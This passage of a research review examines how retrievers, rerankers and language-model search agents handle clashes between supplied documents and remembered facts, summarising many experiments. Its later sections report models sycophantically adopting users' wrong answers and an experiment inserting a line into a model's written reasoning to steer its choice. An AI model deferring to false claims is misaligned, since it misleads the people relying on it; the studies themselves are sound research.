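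Pretraining seems to be the main source of the effect. Avigad and colleagues found that knowledge scores from the original language models, before any retrieval training, still correlated positively with the finished retrievers' rankings for all eight retrievers, at 0.13 to 0.60 for answer-only pairs and 0.19 to 0.31 for conflict pairs. Training on questions may add to the effect, since both further-trained versions of Spider had higher correlations than Spider. But DPR was also trained on questions, and it had the lowest preference rates.

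### How far the result reaches

The 65% figure is a poor guide to how often real searches go wrong, because the conflict pairs varied greatly in difficulty. When the question asked who manufactured a product, the wrong-relation passage might say that the same company owned it, which is close to an answer. The retrievers ranked such passages higher between 64% and 100% of the time. When the question asked which country had diplomatic relations with another, the wrong-relation passage said that the two shared a border, and no retriever with enough examples preferred it more than 1.1% of the time. The correlations were more consistent. Avigad and colleagues calculated them separately for each relation and retriever with at least 30 examples, and 84 of 91 were positive for answer-only pairs and 75 of 91 for conflict pairs.

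A retriever might also favour India without having learned anything about Mukul Roy, because the name is common there. That association would still be a kind of memory, and it would also make the Bulgarian passage rank lower.

Another possible explanation is that dense retrievers favour text that is easy for a language model to predict, whatever the question. Earlier research reviewed in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) suggests that they do. "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" is easier to predict than the same sentence with "Bulgaria". Scoring both passages against an unrelated question would help to separate the explanations, because a general preference for predictable text should appear there too. Which explanation is right affects how to fix the problem. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish biases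 that arise between a query and a document from biases in how a retriever encodes documents, and stress that changing the query has limited effect.

Avigad and colleagues used only examples in which the knowledge score favoured the familiar answer, so their preference rates apply only to facts of that kind. Such examples made up 59% of the candidates for Contriever and 72% to 84% for the other retrievers. The excluded examples, in which the score favours the wrong answer, would have been a stronger test, because a retriever that searches by its expected answer should rank the wrong passage higher.

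They also required both answers to be single tokens, to avoid comparing the probabilities of words with those of longer phrases. This rules out most people's full names, which are often the answers that change when a company or country gets a new leader. Avigad and colleagues mention seeing the same bias with longer answers, but only anecdotally. The passages were all single sentences written from templates, whereas a real page contains many names and facts that could affect its score.

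To get closer to real searches, the researchers used QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. "Who is a sibling of George Washington?" is a question of this type. They called a correct answer known if it was among the model's five most likely tokens, and unknown if it ranked below the top 20. Then they ran each question against a natural corpus and checked where evidence for each answer ranked in the top 100 results. Every retriever tended to rank evidence for known answers higher than evidence for unknown ones.

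All the answers were correct, so a preference for true statements can't explain this result. Fame might explain it, because the answers a language model knows are likely to have more, and more detailed, pages about them, and those pages could rank higher for that reason alone. Running BM25 on the same questions would show how much of the preference comes from the corpus, since BM25 has no learned knowledge of the answers.

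### Rerankers and beliefs in the query

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each of the retriever's top results and then reorders those results. The reranker could correct the retriever's mistakes, but any belief in the query also affects its ranking.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite 3,610 questions from Natural Questions without changing the correct answers. Some rewrites assumed a wrong answer ("In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"), some contained a false claim about the subject ("Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"), and the rest added an irrelevant sentence.

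With passages from Contriever, a dense retriever, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 45.8% of the original questions correctly and 39.5% of the rewritten ones. With BM25, accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. The relative drop was about 14% with both retrievers, so the experiment provides no evidence that the dense retriever's memory made the drop larger. The answering model also saw the rewritten questions, so it may have answered incorrectly even when the passages were ranked well.

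Liu and colleagues' rankings are more direct evidence. For 2,728 of the rewritten questions, at least one of Contriever's top 100 passages contained the answer. A standard reranker put such a passage first for only 36.5% of these questions and in the top five for 66.8%. A system that kept only the top five passages would therefore have dropped the answer for about a third of them. The figures cover only rewritten questions, and some of the low-ranked passages would probably have ranked low for the original questions too.

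To improve on this, Liu and colleagues built CoRM-RAG, which ranks a passage by how well it should protect the answer from a misleading question. For training, they wrote about five misleading versions of each question and had a larger model, the teacher, answer every version with the same passage. The passage's score was the share of correct answers:

$$s_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[M(\tilde{x}_k, d) = y\right]$$

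Here *M* is the teacher, *x̃*<sub>*k*</sub> is one of the *K* misleading questions, *d* is the passage, and *y* is the correct answer. A smaller model then learned to predict this score from the question and passage alone, so it could rerank results quickly.

CoRM-RAG ranked a passage containing the answer first for 48.3% of the 2,728 questions and in the top five for 77.8%. Accuracy on all the rewritten questions was 52.6%, compared with 40.9% with the standard reranker. But accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 46.1% to 53.9%, so about two-thirds of the improvement was unrelated to misleading wording. The standard reranker had trained on a different set of questions, which may explain much of the gain on the original questions.

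The training method also lets the teacher's memory affect the scores again. A useless passage gets a full score if the teacher answers correctly from memory, and a passage with a correct but unfamiliar fact gets zero if the teacher doesn't accept it. Other rerankers depend on the answering model even more directly. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) trains a reranker to choose passages that suit a particular model. *CAR* (2026) moves documents up or down according to their effect on the answering model's confidence, which improved rankings on four benchmark datasets. When the model's memory is out of date, though, a document that corrects it might well lower the model's confidence and therefore rank lower.

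Leading questions are a particular concern in medicine. A Monash University outline of a research project on health questions gives the example of someone who asks whether a supplement prevents a disease and gets an answer that cites only the positive trials. The outline cites a 2025 manuscript by Wan, Venditti and colleagues, *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?*, for the finding that retrieval systems can favour evidence that confirms a query's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. *FVA-RAG* (2025) traces the same problem to retrievers that rank by similarity, and proposes treating the model's first answer as a draft and searching for evidence against it.

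The misleading beliefs in Liu and colleagues' questions came from an imagined user, but a search agent can also introduce mistaken beliefs of its own. If it remembers Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive and writes that into a query, the reranker receives much the same text as it would from such a user.

### When the right document ranks too low

A small bias toward familiar answers can hide a document if enough competing documents benefit from it. Suppose that a corpus contains one new page naming a country's current president and six old pages naming the previous one. On relevance alone, the new page would score 8 and each old page 7.5. If the retriever adds one point for the familiar name, the old pages rise to 8.5 and the new page drops from first place to seventh. An agent that receives five results then sees only the old name and has no reason to suspect that the corpus contains a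 different one.

Replacing a whole corpus is therefore safer than adding a page to an old one. When Lewis and colleagues swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's, they removed most of the pages that described Kuczynski as the current president of Peru, which left little for a biased retriever to prefer. They also used DPR, the retriever with the lowest preference rates in Avigad and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the stronger retriever in the *BrowseComp-Plus* tests, had the highest rates in answer-only and conflict pairs. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as retrievers use more knowledgeable language models.

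Retrieving more results helps only if a later step can pick out the right one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CoRM-RAG's accuracy on the rewritten questions rose 8.7 points when it chose from 100 candidates instead of 10, while the standard reranker didn't benefit from the larger pool. An agent could also read further down the list, but that takes time and fills its context with old pages.

A keyword retriever ranks documents without any memory of the answers, but GPT-4.1 answered less than half as many *BrowseComp-Plus* questions with one as with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Keyword search is more useful for diagnosing failures. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) used keyword search, so when a false hypothesis kept contrary evidence out of the results, the cause was the agents' queries rather than the ranker's memory.

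## How a model chooses between a supplied document and its memory

Suppose the 2026 report on Omar Haddad's salary does reach the agent that remembers Anna Lindqvist as chief executive of Brackwell Ferries. The agent must then choose between the report and its memory. Researchers call this disagreement a context-memory conflict, and most of them study it without having the model search. They supply a passage that contradicts the model's memory and see which answer it gives.

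### The supplied-passage design

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question closed-book and record its answer.
2. Write or edit a passage so that it supports a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with the passage in the prompt.
4. Count how often the model gives the remembered answer, the passage's answer, or neither.

Several papers report the result as a memorization ratio:

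$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here *f*<sub>*m*</sub> is the number of remembered answers and *f*<sub>*c*</sub> the number taken from the passage. The ratio ignores all other answers, so it can overstate how often the model gives the remembered one. If a model gives the remembered answer to 20 questions out of 100, the passage's answer to 40 and something else to the other 40, the ratio is 20/60, or 33%.

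Because the researcher chooses the passage, neither the model's query nor the retriever's ranking can affect the result. If the model doesn't adopt the new answer, the cause is how it reads and answers. But the passage often comes with no information about its source, so the model has little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, ran an early version of this experiment. They fine-tuned T5 to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then replaced every mention of the right answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that the country fought Germany in the First World War. The researchers kept the questions that the model had answered correctly with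 the original passage, and treated a return to that answer as a sign of memory. They didn't test whether the model could answer the questions without a passage.

A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the set of questions. A model fine-tuned on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Much of this memory came from fine-tuning. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions it was fine-tuned on, but only 1.5% on questions from the same benchmark whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

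In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite in chat models. They recorded each model's answer from memory and the background it gave in support, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. For example, if a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the new passage might describe Jeff Dean in that job. They dropped cases where a passage failed to support its answer or where the model changed its answer after rereading its own background. The model then chose one of the two answers or "uncertain". On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts, two contrary passages reduced the memorization ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

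Xie and colleagues explain the disagreement by coherence. If an editor replaces "Washington, D.C." with "London" in a passage about the US capital, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument, which doesn't fit the new name. When they tested swapped names themselves, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the answer from memory much more often than they did with fluent passages. That comparison is better evidence than the gap between the two papers, which used different models, questions and answer formats. Most swapped passages were still grammatical. When Longpre and colleagues graded a sample by hand, 84% of the swaps were grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals.

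*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models from four families, comparing a single false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same kind of claim. Every model adopted the false answer more often when given the passage, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because adding a similar amount of text about plant cells to the single sentence made some models follow the false claim more often and others less.

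A search agent usually reads sources that disagree, because a search can return a new page along with several old ones. Xie and colleagues tested such mixtures by adding passages that supported the model's remembered answer.

| Passages for memory | Passages against memory | ChatGPT, memorization ratio | GPT-4, memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
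| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 kept its remembered answer half the time even when passages contradicting it outnumbered passages supporting it by two to one. With one passage for each answer, ChatGPT gave the contrary answer 56.7% of the time. Shortening the contrary passage to a bare statement reduced this to 18.8%, while shortening the supporting passage in the same way had almost no effect. A one-line correction on a website may therefore be much less likely to change a model's answer than a full article would be, at least when the model is also given an older article.

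### Confident memories and implausible documents

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answers in the source documents by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. Changes to names ranged from slight (Bob Green becomes Rob Greene) to comical (Blob Lawnface). The table shows what four of the six models did when only the model's memory or only the document was right.

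| Model | Document wrong: kept memory | Document wrong: followed document | Document right: kept memory | Document right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

The four models seldom kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was correct. They more often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the document, and GPT-4o did this nearly twice as often as Claude Opus. All four followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones, so they weren't simply copying whatever they read.

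Models adopted a document's answer less often when it was further from the truth, and less often when they had assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave without the document. For example, one question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o's answer without a document was 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

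This filter is useful against typing errors and jokes, but it can't distinguish them from surprising facts. If a company's founder resigns a week after denying any plan to leave, a model with only the denial in its memory may treat a correct report of the resignation as implausible. Wu and colleagues altered correct documents to make them wrong, so the implausible answers in their data were never true.

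### When rejecting a document is rational

A model that keeps its remembered answer after reading a contrary document isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that a source is right 80% of the time, and that all its errors name the same rival answer. A model gives its remembered answer A a probability of *p* and the rival B the remaining 1 − *p*. It then reads a document from this source that names B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes:

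$$P(A \mid \text{document names } B) = \frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)}$$

The document is four times as likely to name B when B is true as when A is true, so reading it divides the odds on A by four.

| Confidence in memory before reading | Confidence in memory after reading |
|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% |

When a document from a source that is 80% reliable contradicts a model's answer, a model that was 95% confident should keep its answer and one that was 60% confident should switch, because the break-even point equals the source's reliability. The document should lower the first model's confidence to 83%. A second contradicting document from an equally reliable and independent source should lower it to 54%, and a third to 23%. Copies of the first document should change nothing, though a model may find it hard to tell that two web pages share an origin.

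The assumption that all errors name the same wrong answer fits a popular misconception or a planted falsehood. If the source's errors were instead spread evenly over ten wrong answers, a document naming B would be much stronger evidence for B, and a 95% prior would fall to 32%.

The calculation also assumes that a model reporting 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. In Kale's closed-book tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points. If the model is right only 85% of the time, its confidence after reading should be 59%, so the choice is much closer than the reported 95% implies.

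The effect of prior confidence in *ClashEval* is in the direction this explanation predicts. Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 relied more on memory when they had trained it with less relevant passages, which makes sense if training teaches a model how much to trust its source.

Bayes' rule also justifies some of the preference for memory that Xie and colleagues call "confirmation bias" in their mixed-evidence results. Two equally credible passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a model should go back to the answer it preferred before reading them. The effect of order is harder to defend, because the evidence is the same either way. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

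### What the task calls for

A user who asks a model to summarize a report wants the report's claims, even if they are wrong, but a user who asks it to check the report wants it to draw on other knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the same conflicts between a document and a model's memory under both kinds of instruction. A later version adds GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

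Researchers counted a claim as a model's belief only if the model supported it under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible passage that contradicted it. For example, if a model believed that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one would attribute them to a dance party.

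When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one, so the instruction mostly failed when the contradiction was believable. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the overall scores but not the pattern.

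The questions came from collections in which published sources disagree, and a passage may change a model's belief about such a question more easily than its belief about the capital of France. The results therefore probably overstate how often a passage would change a model's belief about a settled fact.

The same conflict can distort the grading of these experiments, because researchers often use another model to check answers against a key. In one example, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the key was "yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Sun and colleagues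 used multiple-choice questions for most of their tests to avoid this problem.

### Three proposed regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the older papers disagree because they studied different situations. The framework has three of these, which it calls regimes, and names a main influence in each:

- When the model reads one document and nothing else brings its own answer into play, the quality of the document matters most.
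- When the model's answer and a contrary document are both in view, the model's certainty matters most.
- When the instructions say which source to use, the instructions matter most.

On this account, the first regime includes the experiments by Longpre and colleagues and the test in which Xie and colleagues supplied two contrary passages, and the results differ because swapping names in a document produces a poor document. The second regime covers the tests with mixed evidence.

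Jeripity Venkata then ran new experiments with 450 PopQA questions and five recent models. Each document was one sentence giving a wrong answer. Wikipedia page views for the question's subject served as a proxy for the model's certainty. In the second regime, the model's own closed-book answer appeared in the conversation as its earlier reply, followed by the contrary sentence as a new source. The third regime used 100 questions of the same kind. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer.

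| Model | Document alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

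When the instructions were to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer every time.

GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the user told it what it had answered earlier, but only 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply. An agent that writes down a guess before it searches is closer to the second case, so experiments that supply only a document may overstate how readily an agent will accept one.

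### Do the regimes predict anything?

A framework can explain old results just by sorting them into suitable groups, so predicting new data is a better test. The framework's own experiments tested two of its three claims this way. Certainty mattered once the model's own answer was in view, clearly for four of the models and barely for Gemini. Instructions had a large effect on all five, though most people would have expected that.

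Certainty should make little difference in the first regime, but Llama followed the lone document on 94.7% of the obscure subjects and only 72.0% of the famous ones. DeepSeek's document-following fell more when it saw its own earlier answer than when it was instructed to use its own knowledge, which counts against the claim that instructions are the strongest influence. However, about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies after seeing its own answer matched neither source, so part of that drop was hedging.

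Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not testing the claim about document quality, which is supposed to reconcile Longpre and colleagues with Xie and colleagues. All the new documents were single sentences of the same kind. The framework therefore only categorizes existing data for that part of the dispute.

Results from other researchers give the framework mixed support. Fouilhé and colleagues weren't testing it, but they mostly used a first-regime set-up, a false statement followed by a question. A coherent passage persuaded every model, as the framework predicts. But 17 of the 31 models also answered from memory noticeably more often when the country's name was common in written text, and the framework gives familiarity no such role in the first regime. The effect was absent in two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, so it may be fading as models train on more data. *ClashEval* also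 supplied documents without the model's earlier answer, and in all six subject areas the model's confidence affected whether it accepted the document.

The effect of wording is also hard to fit into these regimes. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of…" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. One could call this a change of task and place it in the third regime, but only after seeing the result.

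*Task Matters* conflicts with the framework more directly. GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge and failed on about two-thirds of the questions that came with a plausible contradiction. When Jeripity Venkata gave GPT-5.5 a similar instruction, it followed the document only 6.1% of the time. The newer model may be better at following the instruction, but the materials also differed. Sun and colleagues used full passages on disputed questions, whereas Jeripity Venkata used one sentence and warned that it might contain errors. If the materials explain the gap, document quality matters even when the instructions specify which source to use, and the regimes are less separate than the framework implies.

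### Tool results and popular misconceptions

A model may treat the output of a tool differently from a passage in its prompt. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models to answer questions, mostly in mathematics and science, once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of the questions: 7.2% where the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where the remembered one was right and 4.2% where neither was.

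Cheng and colleagues then showed the model both answers and asked it to settle the conflict. By their definitions, GPT-4o ended up with a wrong answer in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool had been right and 41.7% of those where only memory had been right. It therefore settled about 58% of these conflicts correctly. Always choosing the tool would have settled 73% correctly (7.2 of every 9.9), so GPT-4o gave its memory more weight than its accuracy on these questions justified.

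It's less clear how much of this was a conflict with memory in the usual sense. A model can get different results for the same sum, with or without a calculator, because it reasoned differently each time. Comparing two runs without tools would show how much disagreement comes from differences in reasoning alone.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite extreme, which they call context compliance, where a model follows a document even though its memory holds the correct answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the only document. The model answered 15.0% correctly. They didn't also ask these questions without a document, so some of the wrong answers may have come from Gemini's memory.

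A second test did include a closed-book run. The same model answered 44.7% of questions correctly from memory and 63.0% with documents that the researchers had altered to mislead it. The altered documents helped overall, probably because many still contained enough other evidence to reach the right answer. A model's score with false documents is not enough to tell whether it gave up something it knew or resisted the false information.

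Chen and colleagues had models write down the document's answer, their own answer and the reason for choosing between them. They then inserted a line into this written reasoning, stating that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the document. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. This could mean that Gemini's choice depended on its written reasoning, but the inserted line was partly an instruction, and Gemini may simply have followed it. The same insertion changed accuracy very little for three Claude models, so their written reasoning may have had little to do with how they chose.

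### Real documents and facts that change

Almost all of these experiments used passages that researchers or models wrote for the purpose. Augenstein's 2025 lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, compared such passages with evidence retrieved for real fact-checking. The retrieved evidence rarely contradicted the models' memory outright, and models rejected it less often than the artificial tests suggest. The models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, possibly because it is direct and assertive.

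The lecture also describes a comparison by Augenstein and colleagues in which models gave up facts that never change more readily than facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. A fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance better than its popularity did. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a model by editing a corpus. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of Wikidata edits, but the questions came from PopQA, which mostly asks about stable facts such as who directed a film, and the edits could concern any detail of the subject's entry.

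Under Bayes' rule, a model should trust its memory of a changeable fact less as that memory ages. Suppose a model was 95% sure in 2024 that Anna Lindqvist ran Brackwell Ferries, and that one chief executive in ten leaves each year. By 2026 it should be only 77% sure. If it then reads a page naming Omar Haddad, from a source that is right 80% of the time, its confidence in Lindqvist should drop to about 45%, and it should switch to Haddad. A model that ignores the age of its memory would still be 83% sure of Lindqvist after reading the page.

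## How a wrong starting answer affects a whole search

Tests that give a model a passage contradicting its answer don't show whether the model would have found that passage by searching. To follow a wrong answer through a whole search, researchers put a starting answer into the conversation before the agent begins and record each step it takes. Two studies from November 2026 did this. Xiao and Yu used invented answers, while *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used mistakes that the models themselves had made.

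### A hypothesis about a fictional world

Xiao and Yu's documents describe people, books and events that don't exist, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Each fictional world had 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, written as firsthand records from the time, supported the correct answer, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records credited Maren Corvane, and the other documents were about something else. An agent could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. It had to answer after at most eight of these actions.

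In one condition the agent received only the question, and in another the user added "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu ran 200 questions with ten models, but excluded Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing. Each pair of figures below gives the rate without the user's suggested answer, then the rate with it. "Opposing evidence" means a document that supports the correct answer.

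| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Retrieved opposing evidence | Opened it | Gave the planted answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
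| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT models lost the most accuracy, and the opposing evidence usually didn't reach them. The planted name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries without the hint and 79% with it. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. As in the Brackwell Ferries example, the wrong name in the query probably kept the other documents out of the results. In the 66 trials where Sol had the hint and opened opposing evidence, it never gave the planted answer.

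Searching for the name is reasonable, since the user asked for a check, but it is a mistake to stop once some documents support it. The design probably made that mistake more harmful than it would be on the web, because Xiao and Yu gave the documents on each side different vocabularies so that they could classify the queries. A real page that corrects a false attribution usually mentions the wrong name too, so a search for that name could find it.

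Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the opposing evidence but did not open it. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 retrieved and opened it almost as often as before, but then sided with the user more often. A better search tool would not have helped those two models much.

Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, but another kind of bad start did affect it. In a separate test with no hint, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to show one document for each candidate answer and a neutral one, and allowed three actions. When the document for the wrong candidate came first, Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document for the right candidate, but it did in 43% of the other 142. When models were given all the evidence in full and didn't have to search, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten. So an agent with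 no prior belief can pick up a wrong answer from the first result and stop searching.

### Memory, deference or context

No model had an answer about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables until the user supplied one. The losses in the table therefore show how agents respond to a user's claim, not what happens when an agent remembers something false. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that trust in the user, or sycophancy (excessive agreement), could produce the same pattern. Correct hints raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, so the models followed correct hints as well as wrong ones.

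Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was GLM-5's gain of 9.5. These results are weak evidence that an agent's own guesses do little harm, because a model has no relevant knowledge when it guesses the author of a book that doesn't exist, and its guess would seldom match the one wrong name that the documents support. A guess that no document supports is easy to abandon, but an outdated belief about a real company is harder to abandon because old pages still support it.

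Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether it matters that a claim comes from a user in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They took multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a source described as credible much more often than they followed the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. Models therefore seem to defer to users largely because they treat any claim in the conversation as evidence and give unsupported claims too much weight.

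Their results also help explain why some models lost no detectable accuracy in the fictional worlds. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 might have resisted Xiao and Yu's hints because it rarely changes its answer, but that can't explain Sonnet 5, which usually adopts suggestions and still lost no detectable accuracy when it could search. Searching probably protected Sonnet 5 by letting it check the claim.

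### Replaying a model's own mistake

Pagadala and colleagues took their starting answers from the models' own weights. They asked four open models the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions closed-book and kept the questions each model got wrong. This left 285 questions for Qwen3.5, 523 for Nemotron, 542 for Gemma and 493 for gpt-oss.

In their largest experiment, the models did no searching. Each model received up to 3,000 words of passages from the labelled documents, including one that contained the correct answer. In one condition, the conversation also included an earlier turn in which the assistant stated its own wrong answer ("The answer is…"). With the same passages, adding that turn lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points (95% interval 12.2 to 19.9), from about 73% to 57%. It changed 102 of Nemotron's answers from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The other three models' accuracy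 fell by two points or less.

More forceful wording lowered scores further. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Of the questions it would otherwise have got right, gpt-oss declined to answer 34 and gave the user's answer to 19, while Nemotron mostly gave the user's answer.

The 16.1 points measure how much harder the wrong answer was to correct when it was in the transcript. Nemotron's weights were the same in both conditions, so whatever had produced that answer closed-book was still there when the model read the passages and got 73% right. Memory determined what the mistake was, but the experiment doesn't measure how much memory alone lowers accuracy, because that would require a comparison with a model that had no wrong answer to begin with.

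The passages affected the models' answers more than the replayed answer did. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages on the same topic that lacked the correct answer, Nemotron repeated its earlier confident answer 88.9% of the time, and the other models did so 37.9% to 63.0% of the time. When the passages contained the correct answer, the rates fell to 27.5% for Nemotron and 3.0% or less for the others.

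Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found a larger effect of the transcript in a different model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni took multiple-choice questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a short note giving the right option. The model then answered 80% correctly, but only 23% when its earlier reasoning and wrong answer also appeared in the conversation. Part of the 80% is luck on a second attempt, because the model gets these questions right only some of the time. In a parallel test with correct first answers, the model resisted bad advice when its answer was replayed, whether Ni presented that answer as the model's own or as another participant's. Having a worked argument for the answer in the conversation seems to matter more than whose answer it is.

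Xiao and Yu found a similar effect from fruitless searching. They began some conversations with ten searches along a dead end and checked whether the agent switched to the line of inquiry that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no earlier searches, 87% of the time after ten searches on neutral topics, and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. For seven other models, the dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral searches. Describing the earlier searches as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference to any model.

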